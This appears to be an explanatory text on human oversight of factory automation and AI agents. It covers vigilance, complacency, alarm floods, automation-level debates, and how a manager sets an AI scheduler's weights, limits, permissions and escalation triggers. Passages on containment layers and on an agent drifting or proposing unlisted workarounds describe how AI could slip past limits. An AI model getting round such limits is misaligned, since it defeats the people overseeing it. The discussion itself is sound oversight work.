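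A statistical rule of thumb can help a plant judge how much evidence is enough. After *n* checked decisions without an error, one can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. If the plant's scheduler proposes ten changes a day, 30 days without a mistake would put its error rate below 1 percent with the same confidence. This holds only if conditions stay the same and the technician really checked all 300 changes.

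People also have to rebuild their confidence in a system when it changes. The underwater consultant told Bosch and colleagues about engineers who extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its fail-safe. He blamed the skipped tests rather than the autonomy.

Factory workers have a more basic need for clear responsibilities. In *The Best Manufacturers Build AI with Workers Not for Them*, a consultancy report, workers describe being unsure what they are still responsible for and "when we're supposed to step in". An operations manager said that when the tools disappoint, "We feel like we're the problem." The report recommends involving workers from the start, beginning by breaking each job into its tasks and judgements. For the technician at the electronics plant, that would mean a written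 list of the stops she must attend, the changes she may veto, and who covers the screen while she repairs a line.

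## Why do supervisors on the loop miss faults or step in too late?

A technician who knows which stops to attend and which changes to veto can still miss a fault, or reach it after the damage is done. The usual explanation has more to do with how automation changes the job than with carelessness. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic version in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about process plants such as refineries and power stations, where material flows continuously and operators work from a control room.

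### Bainbridge's argument

Her case can be set out as five premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the rest.
2. The rest consists mainly of monitoring the automation and taking over when it can't cope, so the cases that reach a person are rare and hard.
3. Handling a hard case requires practised skill and an up-to-date picture of the process.
4. People acquire both by controlling the process themselves.
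5. Automation takes that control away from them.

Automation therefore prepares people badly for the work it leaves them. Bainbridge writes that the operator's new task "is only possible for someone who is in on-line control". The problem gets worse as the automation improves, because operators take over less often and so get less practice. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

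The second premise doesn't hold everywhere. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, as with Toyoda's loom, which stopped itself when a thread broke. Most faults on a circuit-board line can be handled this way, because stopping the line only loses ten boards a minute. Aircraft in flight and some chemical processes have to be stabilised instead.

Supervisors don't always lose practice either. Bainbridge accepts that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience. By the figures in the previous section, the technician who looks after eight lines at the electronics plant makes about 55 repairs in an eight-hour shift, so she will be good at clearing feeders and realigning stencils. The argument about lost practice applies to rare faults, such as one she meets once in five years.

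A person asked to check that a computer is deciding correctly can't do so in real time, because the plant installed the computer to decide faster than a person and take more into account. When the computer rearranges orders across eight lines, a technician can see whether line 6 has the components for its next job, but she can't tell whether a better schedule existed. Bainbridge concludes that the person monitoring can judge only whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. If people must follow the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient.

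### Declining vigilance

First, supervisors can miss faults because their attention lapses. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research, in which people watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. She concludes from such studies that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

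That limit comes from people with nothing else to do, and the technician at the electronics plant rarely goes half an hour without a call. If each of her eight lines runs for an average of 60 minutes between calls, the chance that all eight run for the next 30 minutes without a stop is under 2 percent. If the plant buys better machines that average ten hours between calls, that chance rises to 67 percent, and her job becomes the kind in which attention fades.

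Bainbridge proposes using an automatic alarm with a sound to do the monitoring. Someone must then notice when the alarm itself fails, and the operator won't if it has worked for years. The old method of making operators write down readings at fixed times doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She also doesn't favour adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because an operator who often sees the computer fail will stop trusting it.

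Controlling a process by hand only partly protects against missed faults. Bainbridge says that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control, but may be just as poor as supervisors at noticing changes in the others.

### Complacency

Complacency can look the same from outside, but it affects operators who are alert. After a long period without trouble, they check the automation less often and spend the time on other work. Complacency also differs from automation bias at an approval gate, because the complacent supervisor isn't looking at the screen.

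Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed the effect in 1993 with a simulated flight task. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. Those whose system had been consistently reliable missed more of its failures than those whose system had varied in reliability. Participants caught nearly all of the failures when monitoring the engines was their only task, so the misses depended on the competing work as well as on trust in the system.

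This behaviour seems rational. Suppose one check in a thousand would reveal a fault that no alarm has caught. At 30 seconds a check, the technician would need more than eight hours on average, a whole shift, to find one. Skipping a check to repair a stopped line is probably the right choice for output each time, but if she nearly always skips it, a fault without an alarm can go unnoticed for hours. A manager who wants the checks done has to set aside time for them, because telling her to be more careful doesn't change how long they take or how rarely they find a fault.

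Too little trust is also a problem. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made the system perform worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### Losing track of the process

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on. The usual definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The technician might read that line 3's paste printer is using less paste than usual (perception), realise that the stencil's openings are clogging (understanding) and expect weak joints within the hour (projection).

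Bainbridge noticed that this knowledge takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They carried predictions and half-made decisions in their heads, more than a list of readings. Someone called from another task to take over an automated process has none of that, so she has to act on very little information or spend time catching up while production continues, at 1,200 boards every 15 minutes in the electronics plant.

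In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people carry out a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a decision. They varied how much of the deciding the system did, then had it fail so that people had to continue without it. Those with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. People who had kept more control over the decisions while the system was working lost less situation awareness.

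Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. People watching a program choose a route only take in the information, instead of using it to make the choice themselves. If so, better displays will not fully solve the problem, because a supervisor can see every reading without thinking about any of them. However, Endsley and Kiris inferred this explanation from the pattern of results, and a laboratory navigation task differs greatly from a factory shift.

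A supervisor also has to keep track of the automation, including which mode it is in. Endsley cites an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. A supervisor could make the same kind of mistake on a placement machine that accepts corrections in either millimetres or hundredths of a millimetre, if somebody changed the unit setting on the previous shift.

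Automation can also hide a deteriorating process. If nobody spots the failing oven fan from the previous section, the controller keeps adding power, and the temperature drops only after the heater reaches full power. The supervisor sees what looks like a sudden failure, although it has been developing for hours. Bainbridge calls this camouflage. She recommends that the system monitor what it controls for unusual changes, and that automation fail obviously. Gradual degradation, which an engineer might consider good design, gives the supervisor nothing to notice.

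### Skills that fade

Operators need physical skills to control a plant manually, and these deteriorate without use, particularly the judgement of how much to change a control and when. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators moving a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made very few adjustments, and the output moved smoothly to the new level. When inexperienced operators made the change, the output swung above and below the target. After years of monitoring, a once-experienced operator may control the plant like an inexperienced one.

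When an oven zone's controller fails, the technician may have to control the zone by hand. If the zone is 10 degrees too cold, she raises the power. The metal takes a few minutes to warm, so she sees no change and may raise the power again. The temperature then overshoots the target and she has to cut the power, perhaps by too much. Meanwhile, she can't tell whether the swings come from a fault in the oven or from her own corrections. An operator takes over when something is already wrong, and at that point she needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

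Supervisors' ability to diagnose faults fades when they rarely use their knowledge of the process, because people retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it. They develop a working knowledge of a process by acting on it and seeing the results, and they understand or remember little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The loss would become apparent only after the older staff had retired.

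Written procedures aren't enough, because nobody can write one for every failure. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Some operators arrange this practice themselves. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

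Her evidence on skill is old, and most of it comes from people turning knobs. Her paper doesn't say how fast skills fade, which will depend on the skill and on how well the person learned it. An electronics plant would have to measure this itself, for example by timing technicians on a repair they haven't done for six months.

### Alarm floods

In an emergency, a supervisor can have far too much to notice rather than too little. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than anyone can read and act on them, usually because one fault has disturbed everything connected to it.

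The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A thunderstorm that morning disturbed several units and started a fire, and staff shut down most of the plant but kept a cracking unit running. In that unit, a valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel was stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in, and the vessel vented its contents towards the flare, the tall chimney where a refinery burns off excess gas. The drum that collects liquid on the way to the flare filled up, and a corroded pipe from the drum broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the cloud exploded about five hours after the storm, injuring 26 people, none seriously.

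Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the incident, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each operator would have had less than five seconds to recognise an alarm, acknowledge it and decide what to do.

The alarm-management standard ISA-18.2 treats about one alarm every ten minutes as an acceptable average for one operator, and more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. EEMUA 191, a guide that British industry published in 1999 with Milford Haven in mind, likewise treats ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as about the most an operator can manage. At Milford Haven, each operator's share was 125 in ten minutes, more than twelve times as many.

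The alarm flood was only part of the cause. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists inadequate maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The control-room graphics also gave no proper overview of the process. An overview that compared the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it might have exposed the stuck valve hours earlier. The operators were short of time only at the end of the day. Fewer alarms in the last 11 minutes would have helped them, but by then they had lost most of their chance to prevent the explosion.

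In the electronics plant, the technician already gets about seven ordinary calls an hour, slightly more than one every ten minutes. A compressed air failure would add many more, because placement machines use suction to pick up components. If each line has three of these machines and each machine raises four alarms, the technician gets 96 alarms from one cause. Software can show a single message, "air pressure low", and hold back the individual alarms, but it may also hold back an alarm from a second, unrelated fault. Bainbridge wanted some form of alarm analysis to direct operators to the right part of a large plant, but warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse them.

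### Is there enough time to step in?

An alert, skilled supervisor with a good display still needs time. She can prevent the harm from a fault only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time to harm

with all the times running from the moment the fault begins.

Suppose a conveyor jams inside an oven and the stationary boards start to burn after 60 seconds. The technician needs 30 seconds to notice the jam, 120 to work out where it is and what caused it, and 30 to cut the heaters and clear the way out. That adds up to 180 seconds, so she is two minutes late. Greater skill at diagnosis wouldn't save the boards, because even if she diagnosed the jam instantly, noticing and acting would take the whole 60 seconds.

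The same response is fast enough for slower faults:

| Fault | Time to harm | Time the technician needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveyor jam in a hot oven | 1 minute | 3 minutes | Too late |
| Misaligned printer, if the plant can tolerate up to 50 spoiled boards | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | In time, with 2 minutes to spare |
| Feeder running out of capacitors | 20 minutes | 3 minutes | In time, with 17 minutes to spare |

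The two spare minutes for the printer may not be enough, because the technician may be repairing another line when the fault begins. In the previous section's model, with eight lines and one technician, she would be busy for more than two minutes about one time in three, even if she went straight to the printer after finishing her current repair. A plant that checks the condition using average times for a technician who is free and watching will approve some jobs that nobody can do reliably.

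Engineers can work on any of the terms. A loud, specific alarm might cut the time to notice the jam from 30 seconds to 5, and a rule to switch off the heaters first and look for the cause later might reduce diagnosis to 20 seconds. The total would then be 55 seconds, leaving a 5-second margin if everything goes well. Bainbridge discusses such trained reflexes as a way to "buy time". These reflexes require frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and someone has to make sure the training covers every type of failure.

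She sees no useful role for the operator in failures that develop within a few seconds, so the response has to be automatic, whatever it costs. If engineers can't make a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Manual shutdown is reasonable only if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator diagnoses the problem. In the oven, a sensor that detects the jam and cuts the heaters within a second would easily meet the need for an automatic response. The technician would still diagnose and clear the jam, but without the deadline.

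### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge's argument implies that more automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the main evidence for it, their own 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that each compared different degrees of automation on the same task. At a higher degree, the machine does more of a function or takes over a later one, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information.

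The results of the meta-analysis matched the prediction. The degree of automation had a rank correlation of 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after people had to return to manual control. Situation awareness also fell as automation rose. These losses were most likely to appear when automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing the action for them. A supervisor on the loop is always past that point, because the system acts unless she intervenes.

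In an earlier experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people worked on a simulated control task at various levels of automation. The danger arose slightly later, when people no longer carried out the actions themselves, and they recovered less well when the automation failed. A technician on the loop doesn't carry out the actions either.

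*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015), from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, found the same trade-off in a simulated chemical plant. It compared manual control, full automation and two arrangements in between. In the "intermediate" arrangement, the system proposed actions and the person chose. In the "adaptable" one, the person decided which of four tasks to automate. Full automation gave the best results in normal running and the worst after a fault, while manual control was worse in normal running but steadier. The researchers had hoped that adaptable automation would combine the advantages of manual control and full automation. It beat the intermediate arrangement in normal running but did no better on awareness or fault handling. An earlier experiment in the same project, with 101 psychology students, had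 found no difference between the adaptable and intermediate arrangements.

Researchers dispute whether results from students with a few minutes' training apply to control-room operators. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Situation awareness rose with more automation, but the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

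Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had already raised such doubts in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, which presented four studies on what they called "the road to disillusionment" and listed simulator experiments going back to 1997. In a reply to another researcher, they wrote that human-factors models had shown little ability to predict performance in twenty years of such work.

### What may explain the difference

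Wickens and colleagues concede that the 2014 meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, but they argue that the nuclear experiment did not test the lumberjack effect properly. Their main objection is that the automation did not fail. It was a computerised procedure system that guided crews through their steps, and it kept working in the failure scenario, when a valve in the plant failed to close. A good procedure system may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the system itself stops working or gives a wrong instruction.

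In the electronics plant, these would be two separate tests of a repair assistant that guides the technician through restarting a printer. The assistant may speed up the repair when a part in the printer breaks. But if the assistant leaves out a step, a technician who has relied on it for a year may be slower to notice than one who has always worked from memory.

The two sides also measured awareness differently. Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators how important process parameters were in a given situation. Wickens and colleagues prefer to stop the simulation and ask operators for the parameters' current values, since an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They think importance ratings partly reflect general knowledge of the plant, which licensed operators already have.

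In an experiment on emergency procedures for nuclear plants, Tao (2021) found that a high level of automation reduced mental workload and supported good performance but lowered situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning studied a similar subject and found the opposite result on awareness, so the nuclear setting alone can't explain why the trade-off was missing from their study. This gives some reason to think that the measure and the experimental set-up may matter.

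Another weakness is the small sample, which Wickens and colleagues give as eight crews in each condition. If two of eight crews responded late with little automation and four of eight with a lot, chance could easily explain the difference, although a doubling would matter greatly to a plant. Finding no significant effect in such a small sample is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show both sides of a trade-off. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the lumberjack pattern, but Jamieson and Skraaning discounted them because the performance measures had not.

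These criticisms weaken the nuclear result, but they do not show that the laboratory result applies to experts. Licensed operators train for years, work in crews who can catch each other's mistakes, and know the plant well enough to work out its state quickly. Any of these could protect them from a loss that shows up in a student working alone. By Bainbridge's reasoning, regular simulator training should reduce the trade-off, so finding no trade-off among well-trained crews would be consistent with her argument and would suggest that the training she called for works. The technician at the electronics plant probably falls between the two groups, because she is experienced but works alone and has no full-scale simulator to practise on.

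In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson answered the main objection by questioning the definition of "automation failure". They argued that an overly narrow definition limits what a model can explain, and described three aviation safety events that do not fit it. Milford Haven would also be hard to fit into a narrow definition, because the valve was part of the plant but the false indication that it was open came from the control system, and the operators had to deal with both at once. Fifteen commentaries followed the article, and the disagreement continues.

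Newer research examines software that takes over more of the crew's procedures. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) studied how the level of automation affects workload and trust in simulated nuclear plant operation. Neither workload nor trust shows whether an operator would catch a mistake in the software. That question becomes more pressing with an AI assistant that makes its own diagnosis, because its advice can be wrong even when every light on the panel indicates that it is working. A control-room trial would therefore need some runs in which the equipment fails and others in which the assistant confidently names the wrong valve.

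## What does a person above the loop decide?

A person above the loop works before the system acts and after it has finished, so they don't have to catch a fault in time. At the electronics plant, the production manager has this role for the automated scheduler. He decides what its goals are, what it must never do, which actions it may take by itself, which cases it must refer to a person, and when to review the results. He doesn't approve its plans or watch it make them.

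Managers usually express such decisions in phrases like "be reasonable about overtime", which ordinary scheduling software can't calculate with. Someone has to turn each decision into a number, a rule or a record.

| Decision | Form the system can use | Example for the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| What to optimise | Objective weights | One hour of overtime counts as much as 8 units of output |
| What must never happen | Hard constraints | Nobody works more than 8 hours of overtime in a week |
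| What the system may do | Permissions | It may move orders between lines but not cancel them |
| What must go to a person | Escalation triggers | It asks before delaying any order by more than two days |
| When to review | Audit records and a date | It logs every plan, and the manager reads a summary each Friday |

### Setting the price of overtime

Suppose the plant makes a control unit that needs some finishing by hand, and the scheduler has found two plans for the week. Plan A makes 1,000 units and needs 10 hours of overtime. Plan B makes 940 units and needs none. Each plan is better in one respect, so the scheduler needs an objective weight, a number that fixes how much of one thing is worth giving up for another. Here the weight is the price of an overtime hour, measured in units of output:

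score = units made − price × overtime hours

The manager chooses between plans A and B when he sets the price, even if he never sees either one. Plan A scores 1,000 − 10 × price, and plan B always scores 940, so the two are equal at a price of 6. Plan A wins at a price of 5, where it scores 950, and loses at a price of 8, where it scores 920.

He could try to derive the price from wages. If each unit earns the plant €20 and an overtime hour costs €50 in pay, the hour is worth 2.5 units and the scheduler picks plan A. To get plan B, he has to price the hour above 6 units, or €120. He would then be valuing the effects that payroll doesn't record, such as tired workers' mistakes the next day or their lost evenings at home, at more than €70 per overtime hour. He has to judge whether that amount is right, because it can't be calculated.

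He also can't be sure which plan a given price will produce. Suppose the scheduler finds a plan C, with 985 units and 5 hours of overtime. It then chooses plan A below a price of 3, plan C between 3 and 9, and plan B above 9. A price of 8, which used to produce a plan with no overtime, now produces one with 5 hours.

Some plans are never the best choice, whatever the price. If plan C made only 965 units, for example, plan A would beat it at any price below 7 and plan B would beat it at any price above 5. A manager who wanted this compromise would have to cap overtime at 5 hours and set the price below 5.

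### Hard limits

That cap is a hard constraint, meaning that the scheduler rejects any plan that breaks it, whatever the plan's score. With a cap of 8 hours, the scheduler would reject plan A even if it made 5,000 units. Hard constraints therefore suit limits the manager would not trade for output, such as legal rest periods or an oven's maximum temperature.

Every limit still has a cost, and the scheduler can calculate it. With only plans A and B available, a ban on overtime costs 60 units. If the manager sees that figure each week, he can judge whether he still wants the ban.

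There may be no plan that satisfies all of a manager's limits. Suppose an order due on Friday can't be finished without four hours of overtime, and the manager has banned both overtime and late deliveries. The manager needs to have ranked the two limits in advance or set the scheduling software to ask when they conflict. Otherwise, whoever wrote the software decides which limit to break.

A limit also has to bind the system. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe three complementary ways to keep an AI agent within limits. Alignment shapes the agent's tendencies so that it respects the limit when it decides. Internal containment builds restrictions into the agent's decision process, for example by controlling which tools it can call. External containment puts the restriction outside the agent. At the electronics plant, the manager could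 write the overtime cap into an agent's instructions, add a check on each plan before the agent can use the booking tool, and have the booking system refuse any ninth hour. The last measure works even if the agent misreads its instructions, so it is the most important of the three for a limit that nobody may cross.

### Authority to act

The manager also decides how the scheduler may pursue a goal, since it might raise output most by cancelling a small, awkward order or buying components from a new supplier. The manager sets these limits through permissions, which work like the access rights of an employee's computer account. The scheduler might be allowed to read stock levels and shift records, move orders between lines and propose overtime, but not to buy anything or write to a customer.

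Software developers have given agents more freedom than most factories have, and their practice offers some evidence of where people draw this line. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of "loops", specifications that let a coding agent keep working without step-by-step prompts. Thirty-six percent of them include human approval, mostly for actions that destroy something, affect live systems, spend money or reach the outside world. This percentage doesn't measure how carefully people read the approval requests. The paper argues that people should be asked for approval at the irreversible step, because they trust plausible-looking plans too readily.

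The same principle would divide the plant's decisions differently from a rule based on cost. Moving a large order from line 3 to line 7 next week may affect thousands of euros, but the move is reversible until the changeover begins. Scrapping one expensive board involves much less money but can't be undone.

### Escalation

The manager writes escalation triggers, which return a case to a person, and so decides when somebody else will be in the loop. Baum and colleagues list several kinds of trigger, including high uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes and gradual drift across many actions.

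Drift is the hardest to detect because each action can look right on its own. Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each refusal of a meeting has a good reason, such as a scheduling conflict. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students, whose requests tend to come at short notice. The research leader would never have approved that pattern.

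In the plant, the scheduler might give the week's overtime to the worker who is fastest at hand finishing. If the cap is 8 hours a week and the scheduler always chooses her, she works 32 extra hours in four weeks, though no plan breaks a limit. A trigger set at 20 overtime hours in four weeks would alert the manager to the pattern in the third week.

### Records and reviews

For each plan, the scheduler should record the price and limits in force, the plan it chose and the best ones it rejected. Without the rejected plans, the manager can see that there were eight hours of overtime last week but not what it would have taken to avoid them.

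He can't read every entry. Baum and colleagues warn that a system fails as a means of oversight if it produces a million machine-readable justifications that no person can read. He might instead learn from a summary that the overtime cap changed the plan on 18 of the last 20 working days. In that case the cap largely determines the plan, and the price he chose has little effect on it.

The interval between reviews determines how long a bad setting can last. If the price becomes wrong on a random day, for example because of a new wage agreement, it stays wrong for an average of three and a half days with weekly reviews and about 15 days with monthly ones. The corrected setting then has to reach the running system before the next review, or the manager will judge plans that the scheduler made with the old setting. Baum and colleagues suggest reviewing on several timescales, from a check at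 the end of each working period to a broader reconsideration when the responsible person's job or organisation changes.

### "Over the loop"

Researchers have only recently begun to describe this role as a separate one. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, complain that academics, governments and companies have not clearly defined how people should oversee AI or work with it, and that inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Their classification includes a "human over the loop". Baum and colleagues quote another group's description of this person as being "in a position of power with respect to system goals and constraints". This closely matches the production manager's relation to the scheduler.

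The classification doesn't show that the role works well. Singh and Szajnfarber, in *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, expand the usual broad categories into 11 specific arrangements of people and AI, and compare some of them in a simulation. In the simulation, troops have to find a safe route through a minefield. An AI system can assess a stretch of ground from drone data in one minute, while a human expert takes 30 minutes but is more consistent. In the combined arrangement, a human approver sends a stretch to the expert if the AI's confidence is no better than 50/50.

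| Arrangement | Average time | Average mines hit |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75.6 minutes | 0.26 |
| AI with human approver | 101.8 minutes | 0 |
| Human experts alone | 212 minutes | 0 |

The simulation doesn't test control from above the loop, because the approver is in the loop. But someone set the 50/50 threshold in advance. If the approver had sent every stretch to the expert, the AI would have saved no time, and if she had sent none, the troops would have hit mines. Singh and Szajnfarber caution that the trade-off between risk and performance isn't linear and that some arrangements may offer no clear advantage.

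Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, would not count the production manager as a separate category. They call a person in the loop a gate and a person on the loop a switch. They distinguish three modes of being on the loop: watching live, reviewing periodically and setting limits in advance (the "anticipatory" mode). A person above the loop, in the sense used here, combines the last two.

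The disagreement is mostly about names. Baum and Laux accept that setting limits is a different kind of control from monitoring, because the person judges whether the range of permitted decisions is acceptable rather than whether a particular decision was. In their example, a self-driving car's emergency brake acts too fast for anyone to intervene, but a person who can adjust its sensitivity still has anticipatory control over it.

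They also distinguish this from designing the machine. The limit must apply to a live process in a specific setting and, most importantly, the person must be able to inspect the results and revise the limit. An oven manufacturer that builds in a cut-off temperature nobody can change is designing the machine, while a process engineer at the plant who sets a lower limit and reconsiders it every quarter is exercising control. By this test, a manager who once chose the scheduler's weights but has lost the right to change them is no longer above the loop.

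Baum and Laux acknowledge that neither periodic review nor limits set in advance can correct the particular decision being made. They add that their scheme describes a person's causal position, and that she may lack the information, skill or authority to use it.

### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues expand this third mode into an account of how a person should oversee an AI agent. They argue that approving each of the agent's many small actions defeats the purpose of having it, while checking overall patterns reveals some harms only after they have happened. Among Sheridan's five functions, the useful work moves from monitoring to planning and teaching before the agent acts and learning afterwards.

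Managers have long delegated to people in this way, relying on shared understanding. If the production manager asks a human planner to look after smaller customers, she knows roughly what he means from years in the company, and he can ask her whether she sees why it matters. Baum and colleagues think an AI agent offers no reliable equivalent, so the manager has to write his reasons down in what they call a "normative agenda". It contains purposes, boundaries of authority, escalation triggers and "considerations", which are the values and commitments that should guide the agent when its rules don't settle a case.

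Considerations go beyond the five decisions in the table. For example, "Share delays fairly between large and small customers" is neither a weight nor a hard limit, and a conventional scheduler can't use it, but an agent built on a language model might be able to. Baum and colleagues require that the agent "track" the agenda, which means that its behaviour would change if the agenda did. The plant could test this by giving the agent the same week's orders with and without the sentence. If the plans are the same even when delays are unevenly spread, the agent isn't tracking that consideration.

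Under this account, the manager must also explain and justify the agenda to people harmed by the scheduler's choices, such as a small customer, even if he could not have foreseen the harm. Whether he deserves blame is a separate question that depends on how good his explanation is.

Baum and colleagues concede that written agendas and regular inspections can create an illusion of control, with convincing paperwork that changes nothing. They also think the work will overwhelm a person without good tools and protected time. Where current technology can't meet their conditions, they would postpone high-risk uses rather than relax the conditions.

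The account's most serious limit for manufacturing is that it covers only one person supervising one or more agents. It excludes cases where several people share the oversight, where agents negotiate jointly, or where an institution is the responsible party. A factory normally has at least shared oversight and institutional responsibility. At the electronics plant, the production manager prices overtime, the personnel department sets rest periods and the quality engineer limits scrap, all on the company's behalf. The account therefore fits one well-defined loop better than a whole plant. It is also a philosophical argument, and nobody has yet shown that an agenda of this kind improves results even in a single loop.

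### Agent Manufacturing

In the preprint *Agent Manufacturing* (2026), Zhang, a mechanical engineer at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, makes a more sweeping claim about the role. Earlier waves of automation took over physical work and routine decisions but left people to coordinate production, which meant interpreting what customers wanted, assigning work, diagnosing problems, settling conflicts between goals and governing the whole system. Zhang argues that agents built on language models and similar AI are starting to take over this coordination, and calls any production system in which such agents do most of it Agent Manufacturing.

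To qualify, a system has to accept goals in ordinary language, plan long sequences of steps, use machines and software as tools, negotiate between agents, remember earlier work, and give people defined points at which to override it, receive escalated cases and audit it. The plant's scheduler fails the first condition because its goal is a fixed formula. Adding a chat window wouldn't help if the software still translated every request into a pre-programmed action.

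Zhang illustrates the idea with a company that moulds housings for medical devices. A customer wants a part in eleven weeks. One agent proposes a design and flags two features that would be hard to make, and a human engineer approves one of its alternatives. The best press is busy, so a second agent negotiates with agents that represent the machines and then splits another job between two machines. A third detects a dimension drifting, identifies last week's service of a cooling unit as a possible cause and requests a check. Human supervisors set the goals, approve actions above a certain risk and audit decisions afterwards. So people are above the loop for most of the coordination and in it for the design and the riskiest actions.

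Zhang argues that governance should stay with people "for reasons of accountability, not capability". This argument for a person above the loop does not depend on how good the agents become, and benchmarks cannot confirm or refute it because it is a judgement about responsibility.

The agents' greater freedom makes the person's decisions harder. In older factory systems, software agents could only choose among moves that a designer had listed, so an engineer could check the list against the plant's limits. The newer agents can propose moves that nobody listed. If the manager has forbidden the scheduler to cancel orders, an agent might suggest splitting an order into two deliveries six months apart, which no rule mentions. Zhang notes that the old safety method of restricting agents' possible moves doesn't work for the newer agents.

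Zhang calls the preprint's medical example a near-future composite and says that no deployed system fully has any of the capabilities it shows. The evidence includes a 2025 test in which a robot-control model, even after industrial training, succeeded at simple grasping about 60 percent of the time and misplaced parts by up to 2.2 centimetres. Newer models may do better, but many components on a circuit board are only a millimetre or two long. Zhang also accepts that larger versions of today's models may never coordinate a factory reliably, and knows of no coherent research on how a line manager should oversee such an agent.

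### How much of this exists?

The most systematic survey is *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, by Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026). They screened 2,341 publications and kept 88 that described a concrete application or case study of an agent built on a large AI model. They rated each on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which runs from basic principles to routine use. Three-quarters were at levels 4 to 6, between laboratory validation and demonstration, and only eight (9.1 percent) were at levels 7 to 9.

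Zhang relies on this review and calls the 9.1 percent a deployment rate, which overstates what it measures. The figure is a share of publications, not factories, and it could leave out companies that use agents without publishing anything about them. Level 7 also includes prototypes, and only 19 of the 88 publications concern production and manufacturing control.

The review also compares what the new agents are for with the purposes of conventional industrial agents in an earlier survey.

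| Purpose | Share among conventional agents | Share among new agents |
|---|---|---|
| Assisting users | 0% | 30.9% |
| Improving processes | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Monitoring | 8.5% | 15.7% |
| Control | 15.3% | 10.0% |
| Planning | 35.6% | 6.5% |
| Scheduling | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| Dispatching | 13.6% | 4.3% |

The shares are of all the purposes recorded, and one system can have several. Counted by publication, 15 of the 88 involve planning and 11 involve scheduling. Even so, the new agents mostly answer questions and monitor processes, and only three publications showed agents negotiating. Henkel and colleagues suggest that unreliable output may explain why so few agents plan. These systems are therefore least developed in the coordination that Zhang describes, and a production manager above the loop is still more likely to work with conventional software and its weights and constraints.

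Nearly two-thirds of the publications describe interaction with people, 37 percentage points more than in the earlier survey. The increase comes mostly from systems that understand ordinary language. A technician who asks an agent why line 3 stopped is interacting with it, but she has no more authority over it than before. Seven of the 98 suggestions for future work concern human oversight and feedback, which implies that some researchers regard it as unfinished.

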